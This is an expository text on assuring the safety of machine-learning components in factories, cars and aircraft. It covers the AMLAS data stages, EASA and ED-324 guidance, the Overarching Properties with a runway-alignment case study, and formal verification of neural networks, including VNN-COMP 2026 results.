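Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a car that must obey British stop signs. In stage 1, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will encounter. They also consider its speed, its brakes and the number of camera frames in which each sign appears. Based on this, they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1 per cent per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

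The 95 per cent figure applies to frames, so estimating how many signs the car will miss also requires evidence about how the errors cluster. If misses were independent from frame to frame, four in a row would happen about 6 times in a million. But a branch that hides the sign may hide it in every frame. If all the missed frames belonged to the same few signs, the car would miss 1 sign in 20.

In stage 2, the engineers translate the three requirements into a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are genuine and how well it locates them. Because a good result on one of these can offset a bad result on another, the engineers must justify the threshold by showing that a model that reaches it meets all three original requirements. The model must also maintain this score over stated ranges of rain,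 fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

Stage 3 turns this into requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. In the example, completeness means that the data represent every viable combination of the six features. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

Meeting these requirements can take a lot of judgement. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not occur on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The data should contain equally many examples of each sign, but signs warning of particular animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class. This meets the balance requirement by changing which signs count as different, and a reviewer should ask whether that matters for safety. It may be harmless if the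 car only has to slow down, whatever the animal.

### One data requirement for the machine guard

The machine guard's data, for example, must include people kneeling in the danger zone in all the factory's lighting conditions. This requirement begins in stage 1, when a safety engineer watching maintenance work notices that technicians kneel beside the machine. Entries by kneeling people are therefore part of the operating domain, and the limit of 1 missed entry in 10,000 applies to them.

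In stage 2, the team lists the features that could affect detection: posture (upright, bending or kneeling), light (two levels), and visibility (the body is either fully visible or half hidden by the machine). The network has to perform adequately in each of the 12 combinations, and the team counts misses per entry rather than per frame.

Stage 3 produces the data requirement. The verification data must contain at least 200 separate entries for each combination, and the development data must contain enough to learn from. All frames from one entry must go into the same set, because otherwise nearly identical pictures could appear in both training and the test. When the team checks the collected data, it finds only 40 kneeling, half-hidden entries in dim light, so it asks volunteers to stage more. The team must also justify the number 200 and the choice of features, which is harder than counting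 pictures. For instance, nobody has listed carrying a large box as a feature, although a box could hide most of a person.

During stage 4, the developers find in the internal test that their best network often misses kneeling people whose heads are hidden. They record the finding and collect more examples. In stage 5, other people gather the verification data and deliberately include difficult cases, such as grey overalls in front of a grey machine. AMLAS requires this separation from development and accepts verification data that over-represent realistic problem cases. In stage 6, the team moves the network into the hall, where the installer has mounted the camera half a metre higher than in the recordings. Kneeling people now look smaller and flatter, so the team has to repeat some of the tests.

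At the end, a reviewer can trace the case of kneeling technicians from an observation on the factory floor to pictures, a test result and the installed camera. This restores part of the traceability that the network's parameters do not offer. However, the chain runs through the data, and the reviewer cannot tell from it which parameters detect a kneeling person or whether another posture has been forgotten.

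### Guidance for aircraft and cars

EASA has developed the W-shaped life cycle into a more detailed set of expectations, which it calls "learning assurance" in its concept paper. Learning assurance is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. The definition therefore covers both how developers worked and how the component performs.

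Issue 02 of the paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the objectives include documented data quality, tests on independent data, and proof that conversion to the aircraft's hardware has not degraded the model. Another is to quantify bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse the model could perform on unseen data. Meeting this objective takes much more than a record of completed activities, and researchers in MLEAP, a project that supports EASA, have been looking for practical ways to do it.

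EASA initially accepts learned components only below the two highest development assurance levels. It does not lower a component's assigned level merely because the component is part of a larger system.

The industry's own standard has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, formed a joint committee in 2019. It first catalogued the gaps in existing standards, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and then began drafting a standard numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning that stops before deployment and to levels C and below. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

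In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables gave 31 December 2026 as the target. As of early October 2026, neither organisation appears to have published the standard.

The delay matters because EASA wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking on AI (RMT.0742). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had issued a first proposal in November 2025 and that the comment period had closed in March. A second proposal was still to come, as the agency moved towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA had also released a new version of its concept paper in June 2026.

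ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars, covering both faults and functional insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its life cycle runs from safety requirements for the AI component through data, design and testing to monitoring in the field. It also requires an assurance argument explaining why the developers' activities and results are sufficient. Developers set and justify their own performance targets.

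### Should certification look at the process or the product?

Wassyng and colleagues think it was a mistake for software certification to concentrate on process, which they compare to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. In their view, a good process supports a statistical expectation about all the products it yields but offers no guarantee about the one awaiting approval, so a careful company can still deliver a defective pacemaker.

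They also explain why certifiers made this choice. Engineers have not agreed on which measurements would show that a program is dependable, and nobody can test a program completely. Physical products usually behave continuously, so a beam that holds 90 kilograms and 110 kilograms will also hold 100. A program that works for the inputs 90 and 110 may still crash at 100, because software lacks this continuity. Certifiers therefore turned to layers of indirect evidence. The same explanation largely applies to neural networks, where a small change to an image can change the output.

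Product tests also have limits, because they cover only the dangers their designers have thought of. The tipping tests for baby walkers, for example, could not determine whether a baby would fall down unprotected stairs, so regulators later added dynamic tests. Canada eventually banned baby walkers. Wassyng and colleagues consider the ban partly a success because reliable product tests had helped to show that the fault lay in the idea of the walker rather than in poor manufacture.

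Wassyng and colleagues would still keep a role for process, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. They want regulators to agree on an idealised process and the documents it should produce, and then to judge the documents and the product. Their favourite example is the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. The regulator demanded mathematical proofs of correctness, and the operator delivered more than twenty binders of them. The regulator licensed the station but ordered the software to be redesigned so that it would be easier to maintain. The operator and the regulator agreed in advance what the operator would deliver for the new version, and licensing went much more smoothly.

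Habli and Kelly defend using process arguments to expose the assumptions behind product evidence. With Hawkins, they distinguish between whether evidence is of an appropriate kind and whether it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on how rigorously people produced the evidence, which covers their independence and competence, their method and tools, and the extent of audit and review.

Suppose the machine guard detects every person in 30,000 test entries. If the developers split the recordings frame by frame, frames from the same entry will have ended up in both the training data and the test data, and the result will be weak evidence of how well the guard detects people in new entries. A reviewer cannot find this mistake by examining the trained network or the test score, and has to check how the developers made the split. Interpreting this measurement of the product therefore requires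 evidence about the process.

This reply justifies examining the process behind each important piece of evidence, but not approving a component because its developers completed a list of activities. Wassyng and colleagues object persuasively to such approval, and their objection is even stronger for learned components because experience with them is so short.

The same disagreement has arisen over the new aviation standard, ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments in August 2025, gave the standard's title as a "Process Standard". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error,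 the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The committee replies, in effect, that its draft already takes a performance-based approach, with thresholds and accepted errors. If so, the strength of the assurance depends largely on how hard those thresholds are to meet, and a process standard can leave that to each applicant.

### From a completed process to a failure rate

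Suppose the makers of the machine guard have completed all six stages, and an auditor has found nothing wrong. This is good reason to believe that they have avoided some known errors, such as forgetting kneeling technicians or training on the test data. It is also reason to trust their test results as an accurate account of what they tested, but neither conclusion establishes the miss rate, *p*.

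The verification data contain 2,400 entries, 200 for each of the 12 combinations, and 800 of them involve kneeling people. If the network misses 8 of these and nobody else, it has missed 1 entry in 300. In the factory, kneeling people make only 1 entry in 10, so the same performance would mean about 1 miss in 1,000 entries, provided the staged kneeling entries resemble the real ones. The team was right to balance the data and add difficult cases in order to find weaknesses, but the raw score then depends on the mixture of cases the team chose.

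A perfect score would not show that the network meets the permitted rate of 1 miss in 10,000 entries either. Even if the 2,400 entries were a random sample from the factory, a network that missed 1 entry in 2,000, five times the permitted rate, would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting everyone. To support the claim that *p* ≤ 1/10,000, the makers need a larger and representative test. A process can require them to run this test and keep its data separate, but they have to measure the finished network to get the figure.

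The process records become useful again after installation. If the guard misses a technician one evening, the factory can trace the installed model to its training data and test results, and find out whether the team had covered the technician's posture and the lighting. If both were covered, the team may need to check the camera or the converted network. If not, the data requirement was incomplete, and every other machine with the same guard has the same gap.

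## Property-based assurance and the Overarching Properties

A regulator who has checked every step of a development process still has to decide whether the product is fit for approval. In property-based assurance, regulators and engineers first agree on a set of properties that would make any product of a certain kind acceptable. Each applicant then has to show that its product has them.

Holloway (2022), in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, a presentation by a NASA researcher, explains the logic with an imaginary oracle. The oracle is never wrong, but he can only confirm or deny statements. If he confirms that a system is safe enough to approve, nobody needs to know how its makers developed or tested it. The same conclusion follows if he confirms two other statements:

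- Every system with properties A, B and C is safe enough to approve.
- This system has properties A, B and C.

Real regulators have no oracle, but they can use the same argument. The argument is deductively valid, so any doubt must concern one of the two statements. Experts can debate once, for all products, whether the set of properties is sufficient, but each product needs new evidence that it possesses them.

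### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The best-known attempt at a sufficient set of properties began in 2015, when the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop. Daw and Holloway write in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the aim was to generalise the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and combined systems into a few "meta-objectives". The group presented three Overarching Properties publicly in September 2016, then spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for judging whether a product has them. Case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, so in 2019 NASA published the properties without the criteria. The defining document, Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, is not official guidance and may not reflect the working group's unanimous view.

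The three properties are:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and the regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware, software or both that the applicant wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

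For the machine guard, Intent means that the written requirements capture what the factory needs, including the detection of kneeling technicians and the limit of 1 missed entry in 10,000. Correctness means that the guard meets these requirements in the factory hall. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the requirements call for does no unacceptable harm. For example, if the programmers left in a test function that can restart the machine, someone could be injured even if the guard detects every person.

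The evidence for these properties can come from any of the four approaches. Engineers use the severity of possible failures to decide how rigorous the demonstration must be, as in risk-based assurance. Applicants must also define and follow a process for demonstrating the properties. For Correctness, Daw and Holloway accept evidence of a systematic development process, as well as evidence that the finished product meets its specification. In each case, the evidence must support a statement about the product.

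With an established standard such as DO-178C, experts have already accepted the underlying argument, and the regulator checks whether the applicant has met the objectives. With the Overarching Properties, the regulator must also judge the applicant's argument. Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, propose that applicants submit a planned argument early and revise it in response to the regulator's rebuttals until both sides agree. At the end of the project, applicants would submit the completed argument with its evidence. Existing standards would still apply wherever they work well. The FAA might eventually recognise the properties as one accepted route to approval, but regulators have worried about how practical they are. If every applicant argued in its own format, reviews could become slow and inconsistent, so Daw and colleagues suggest a library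 of approved argument patterns.

### Showing that a set of properties is sufficient

Supporters of the Overarching Properties appeal to existing standards. Daw and Holloway argue that nearly all of these standards aim for a product that is properly specified, does everything in its specification, and does nothing it should not. Aviation's safety record is a reason to trust those aims. However, Daw and colleagues say the link between the standards and the properties has been shown only informally, and the safety record comes almost entirely from products whose behaviour engineers wrote down themselves.

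The framework also rests on two assumptions that applicants must state but need not justify: that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour, and that the properties do not cover carrying out the safety assessment. Suppose nobody at the factory knows that technicians kneel beside the machine. The stakeholders do not ask for kneeling people to be detected, so the written requirements match their wishes. The guard meets those requirements in all known conditions, and no surplus part compromises the safety assessment, which does not cover kneeling either. The guard therefore has all three properties but can still miss a kneeling technician.

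A defender could fairly reply that no approval scheme protects against a danger nobody knows about. But the assumption about stakeholders' knowledge matters more for a learned component than for ordinary software, since developers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully write down what they want.

Delseny and colleagues took a different approach in their white paper. They looked for properties that machine learning would need to have and arrived at eight:

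- Auditability: an outsider can inspect the development work.
- Data quality: the data are free of defects and have the features that the task needs.
- Explainability: people can understand the model's behaviour.
- Maintainability: developers can improve the system without breaking its compliance.
- Resilience: the system keeps operating after a fault or error.
- Robustness: the system copes with abnormal or unknown inputs.
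- Specifiability: requirements can describe the system correctly and completely.
- Verifiability: someone can check whether the system meets its requirements.

Delseny and colleagues regard these properties as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the machine guard's network could be robust to changes in brightness and still miss the same kneeling technician in every version of a photograph. Its behaviour could also be explainable but unsafe, if the explanation is that it looks for orange vests rather than people.

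Not everyone agrees that all these properties are necessary. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) points out that, under the FAA's approach, a model could remain a "black box". Applicants would have to demonstrate explainability or robustness only if the safety assessment or the component's specification called for it. Daw and Holloway also object to treating such qualities as Overarching Properties. They place the required degree of robustness in the requirements, and so under Intent, and the tests that demonstrate it under Correctness. The applicant must also explain why those tests are adequate. They treat generalisation to new inputs the same way, but the set of possible inputs is often unlimited. In that case, Innocuity requires an argument that the system stays safe for inputs outside the tested range.

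Specific properties are easier to demonstrate than broad ones, which tell an applicant little about what to measure. But nobody can be sure that a list of specific properties is complete, so broad properties are easier to defend as sufficient. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* considers the Overarching Properties too abstract to provide a complete and usable means of compliance. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction makes them suitable for new technologies, and cite more than a dozen case studies. The case studies show that engineers can build arguments around the properties and find gaps by doing so, but not whether the properties are sufficient. Establishing that would take experience in service with many products approved on this basis.

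### A runway-alignment system with three cameras

In work sponsored by the FAA, researchers from GE have been trying out the Overarching Properties on neural networks. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) covers a backup power supply for a flight data recorder, in which two networks estimate the state of the battery. A failure there would have minor consequences. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) covers a hypothetical system whose failure could be catastrophic, which puts it at level A, the highest assurance level. The FAA has not adopted the findings as policy.

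After touchdown, the system keeps the aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway until the aircraft stops. It could serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each feed a separate subsystem consisting of an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to block images that differ too much from the training data. The network uses each remaining image to compute the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, *d*, and the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, *θ*. The flight management system uses the results from all three subsystems to decide on a correction, which the autopilot carries out. The system has two versions, and a human can override the autopilot in only one of them.

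The researchers chose this example by scoring four candidates. They gave high weight to the AI's complexity and to whether they could publish the work, and no weight to whether good verification evidence already existed. The result is therefore best read as an exercise in constructing an argument.

The images come from a public Stanford collection made with a flight simulator. They show the view from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna as it moves along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The collection contains 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The collection's creators cropped each image, removed the colour and reduced it to 8 × 16 pixels to keep the network small. They trained a separate network on each condition and another on all four. Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all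 four.

The test results are squared-error losses, which combine the errors in distance and angle. Lower values are better:

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

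The networks trained only on daytime conditions fail badly at night, with losses of about 69 to 103. The network trained on all four conditions has a night loss of 15.7, which is lower than that of the network trained on night images alone but still four to six times its own loss by day.

These figures do not show whether the network is accurate enough to steer an aircraft. If the loss is the sum of the two squared errors, in metres and degrees, a loss of 15.7 would correspond to a typical distance error of about 4 metres if the angle were always right, or a typical angle error of about 4 degrees if the distance were always right. An aircraft travelling 4 degrees off course at 50 metres per second drifts about 3.5 metres sideways every second.

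The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A network that is exact on nine images out of ten and off by 12.5 metres on the tenth has almost the same loss as one that is always off by 4 metres. Paul and colleagues do not set a maximum acceptable error, and they list how to estimate failure probabilities for AI models as an open question.

### The premises and their evidence

Paul and colleagues write a separate argument for each property. Each consists of a claim and a set of premises, and the applicant has to support every premise with evidence. They leave the choice of evidence to the applicant, because different systems need different tests. The table summarises the main premises and what the runway study offers in support of them:

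| Property | Premise | Support in the runway study |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable | Sample requirements, with no demonstration that they are complete |
| Intent | The development data fit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Simulator images of one runway in four conditions |
| Intent | Nobody uses the model outside its intended scope | An input filter in the design, but no settled rule for what it should block |
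| Correctness | The developers trained the model appropriately | A description of the network and its training |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the operating conditions | Stated only |
| Correctness | The model and its installed version meet the requirements | Test losses for the model, with no pass mark and no results for an installed version |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition | Sample failure conditions, expressly not a full list |
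| Innocuity | Requirements mitigate every identified failure condition | Two sample requirements, with no test of whether they work |

The study therefore provides material for several premises but does not establish any of them. An applicant would need to do much more to get approval, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs much more work before it is robust and workable.

The sample requirements show how a review of Intent could find mistakes. They require the network to compute the angle *θ* during approach and landing, but they omit the distance *d*, which the flight management system also needs, and they set no limit on the error. They also cover the approach, whereas the images show an aircraft already on the runway. A reviewer can find these problems by comparing the documents, without running the network.

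For Correctness, Paul and colleagues separate development from qualification, the final check for certification, much as AMLAS separates development from verification. Each activity has its own data, so the developers cannot fit the model to the qualification images, and knowledge of the development data cannot bias the people who qualify the model. They check the model after training and again on the hardware that will run it, or on a suitable substitute.

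The two data sets will still resemble each other statistically, since both have to represent the same operating conditions. Using separate teams protects against fitting a model to the test, but it does not show that the test represents a real runway. If the simulator draws wet asphalt unrealistically and both teams collect images from it, the network can learn that appearance and pass the qualification test, even though neither team has seen the other's data.

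### Innocuity without identifiable parts

In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement, then remove it or show that it is harmless. They cannot search a neural network this way because, as *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) points out, they cannot match the parameters in its intermediate layers to requirements.

Paul and colleagues get round the problem with an argument by contradiction:

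1. Suppose that some behaviour of the component could have an unacceptable impact.
2. By definition, this behaviour is a failure condition, and the safety assessment has identified every failure condition.
3. For every identified failure condition, there is a requirement that mitigates its effect.
4. The component meets its requirements.
5. The behaviour therefore cannot have an unacceptable impact, which contradicts the supposition.

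In 2023, Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc solution" to use until engineers can identify the parts of a network. In that version, the requirements on the component itself had to mitigate every failure. This was unrealistic for the runway system, because a network can be wrong about an ordinary image it has not seen before and has no other information with which to detect the mistake. The 2026 version therefore also allows mitigation in the component that receives the network's output.

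The 2023 argument makes Innocuity depend on Correctness, because a requirement protects nobody unless the product meets it. Daw and Holloway report that the researchers established Innocuity for the network that monitors battery health, although they could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. The argument would not support that conclusion without Correctness. The 2026 version counts a downstream requirement as soon as it exists and leaves a separate part of the certification to check that the downstream component meets it. Until someone completes that check, the applicant has shown only a plan for dealing with the failures.

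The argument also depends heavily on finding every failure condition. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that all of them have been found for a non-deterministic system in a real environment. In the runway study, they describe failures of the whole system, the camera subsystems and the networks, and say they have left others out.

One reasonable defence is that engineers do not have to know every cause of a failure if they can list its possible effects. The network supplies only two numbers, so from the outside it can fail only by supplying none, supplying them late or supplying wrong ones. Paul and colleagues similarly count any behaviour that could contribute to a higher-level failure, even if occasional mistakes of that kind are normal for a neural network. A list of effects can be short and still complete, but a safeguard against "wrong numbers" must then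 work for every pattern of wrong numbers, including the same mistake by all three networks at once.

### Could three networks agree on a wrong answer?

The main downstream safeguard in the runway system is an alarm. The flight management system must announce a failure if the results from all three subsystems disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues present the three cameras as a simple example of how to catch a network's mistakes and note that there are other ways.

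Read literally, the requirement calls for an alarm only if no two results agree. If one network is wrong and the other two are right, there is no alarm, but the flight management system could use the two matching results. If two networks make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one. If all three make the same mistake, the comparison does not reveal it.

Shared training makes this more likely. The study describes one model for the camera subsystems and one collection of images, all taken from the right wing. If the designers installed copies of that model behind all three cameras, the copies would have the same weaknesses. The cameras' views would differ somewhat, but all three would operate in darkness at the same time, and the model's loss is much higher at night. An old painted line beside the centre line could also cause errors in all three copies. Training separate networks on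 the same images would introduce some variety, but no network would have trained on conditions missing from those images.

The input filters can also fail together. If fog makes the images from all three cameras look unlike the training data, all three filters may block them. The flight management system would then receive no data, which the safety assessment also classifies as catastrophic. The alarm doesn't supply a correct position either, because it only detects and announces a disagreement. In the version without human supervision, the aircraft would still need something else to steer it.

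Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes possible common modes, in which one cause defeats several safeguards, so the framework requires engineers to examine them. But the framework assumes that engineers do this well, and the applicant need not justify that assumption. For the runway system, a regulator would want evidence of how often the networks are wrong at the same time, or a second source of position data that does not depend on cameras.

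### The same properties in other aircraft systems

Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, applied the Overarching Properties to three publicly available aviation applications. They found some common ground between the arguments, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway, who took part in the study, summarise the differences:

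| Application | Main material for the argument |
|---|---|
| Landing guidance from camera images | Quality of the training data, performance measures and detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Collision avoidance by a network that imitates a validated logic table | Formal verification, combined with a safety net during operation |
| Engine monitoring that combines machine learning with physics | Evidence from transfer learning and the model's behaviour, linked to the safety goals of the whole system |

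The collision-avoidance network has an advantage under Intent because engineers had already validated a table of what the aircraft should do, and they can compare the network's answers with it. Landing guidance has no comparable table listing the correct answer for every possible runway image, so its developers have to rely much more on examples. The same difficulty applies to the GE system at the highest assurance level. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have demonstrated that machine learning is compatible with conventional development assurance only up to level C, two levels below the highest, and only for selected applications such as recognising runway signs.

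## Formal proof about trained networks

When researchers applied the Overarching Properties to a collision-avoidance network, their argument relied mainly on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a written condition. For a neural network, the statement to prove is that for every input in a stated region, the output satisfies a stated condition:

∀*x*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*g*(*x*))

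Here *g* is the function that the trained network computes. The precondition *P* defines the region of inputs, and the postcondition *Q* states what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier searches for a proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write in *When to Trust AI* that the search can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in the region whose output violates *Q*) or without a result.

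### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. An invented network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper:

*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

Let the region be all *x* from −1 to 1, and let the condition be *y* ≤ 2.5. The interval method computes a lower and upper bound for each value in the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1. −*x* also lies between −1 and 1, so *b* lies between 0 and 1, and *y* therefore lies between 0 and 2. These three steps prove the condition for every input in the region, of which there are infinitely many.

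Now let the condition be *y* ≤ 1.5. This is true, because *b* is zero when *x* is positive and *a* is zero when *x* is negative, so *y* never exceeds 1. But the interval calculation treats *a* and *b* as if both could reach 1 at once, and its upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the condition. The bound is not a counterexample either, since it does not show that any input produces a *y* of 2, so the calculation ends without a result.

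One remedy is to split the region. For *x* from 0 to 1, *b* is zero and *y* is at most 1. For *x* from −1 to 0, *a* is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The condition therefore holds in the whole region. Verifiers that split problems this way use a method called branch and bound.

Another remedy is to bound each ReLU unit's output between straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum *s* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, its output is at most *u*(*s* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example, this gives *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the condition without splitting.

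*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting the problem into cases can make a method complete, but each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰.

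### Properties of behaviour and local robustness

The same formula can express different claims. A property of behaviour describes what the network should do throughout a region that is meaningful to the engineers, for example "if an intruder is close, turn away from it". Local robustness starts from one labelled example, such as a photograph of a person, and requires the network to give the correct label for every input within a small distance *ε* of it. For images, *ε* usually limits the change to each pixel, so an *ε* of 1/255 lets each pixel become at most one brightness step lighter or darker.

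Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe the maximal safe radius, the largest *ε* within which the network's output stays the same. A large radius shows that the output is stable, but the output may still be wrong. Measuring robustness against the correct label avoids this problem, but only near labelled images.

### Two studies of aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verification researchers use a version with 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and computes a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

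When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks in 2017, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

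Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarises a study in which he and two colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to analyse a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. They confirmed that the network always turns its own aircraft away from an intruder when both fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. They also found that the network did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

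The proof rules out exceptions that a test campaign could miss, and the counterexample gives developers a specific failure to study and correct. But if the researchers had specified only the property about aircraft flying in the same direction, they would have had a valid proof for a network that still failed to avoid some oncoming aircraft. Engineers can check only the properties they think to specify, just as a risk analysis covers only the hazards they identify.

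### What verifiers could settle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. Its method combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. The results vary a great deal between types of network:

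| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with parameters mostly limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
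| Residual network, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG-16 but left unsettled more than a third of those about vision transformers with a thousandth as many parameters, which contain operations that are harder to bound with linear functions. Difficulty also depends on the region of inputs a question covers. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The percentages do not measure how many ordinary images a verifier could handle, because the people who set the questions about transformers and residual networks had removed many of the easy ones.

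Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small colour pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps per pixel, classified 84 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct under such changes for 66 per cent. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent, and neither network would be accurate enough to protect a worker.

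Verifiers are also software and contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That result is hard to trust because the question set leaves out most cases with a counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

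### From a proof to the machine guard

A proof is much stronger than a test for the images it covers. If each pixel in a 100 × 100 grey-scale photograph of a kneeling technician can stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 4,772 digits. No factory could test them all, but a verifier can determine whether a property holds for all of them at once.

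However, these images all look alike to a person. When the technician reaches for a dropped screw, many pixels change by far more than one step, and the new image lies outside the region. Researchers have begun to verify networks against physical changes such as camera movement, but the movements are tiny. One set of questions included shifts of 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, and the best verifiers settled 99 out of 100. These movements are far smaller than the error made by the installer of the machine guard, who mounted the camera half a metre too high.

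Suppose the makers prove that the network detects the person throughout a large collection of regions. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen entry produces no image in any of them. Then *p*, the chance that the network misses an entry, is at most *q*. To show in this way that *p* ≤ 1/10,000, the makers would need to know that *q* ≤ 1/10,000. But *q* depends on how people in the factory move and dress and on how well the hall is lit, so the makers cannot prove this bound by analysing the network.

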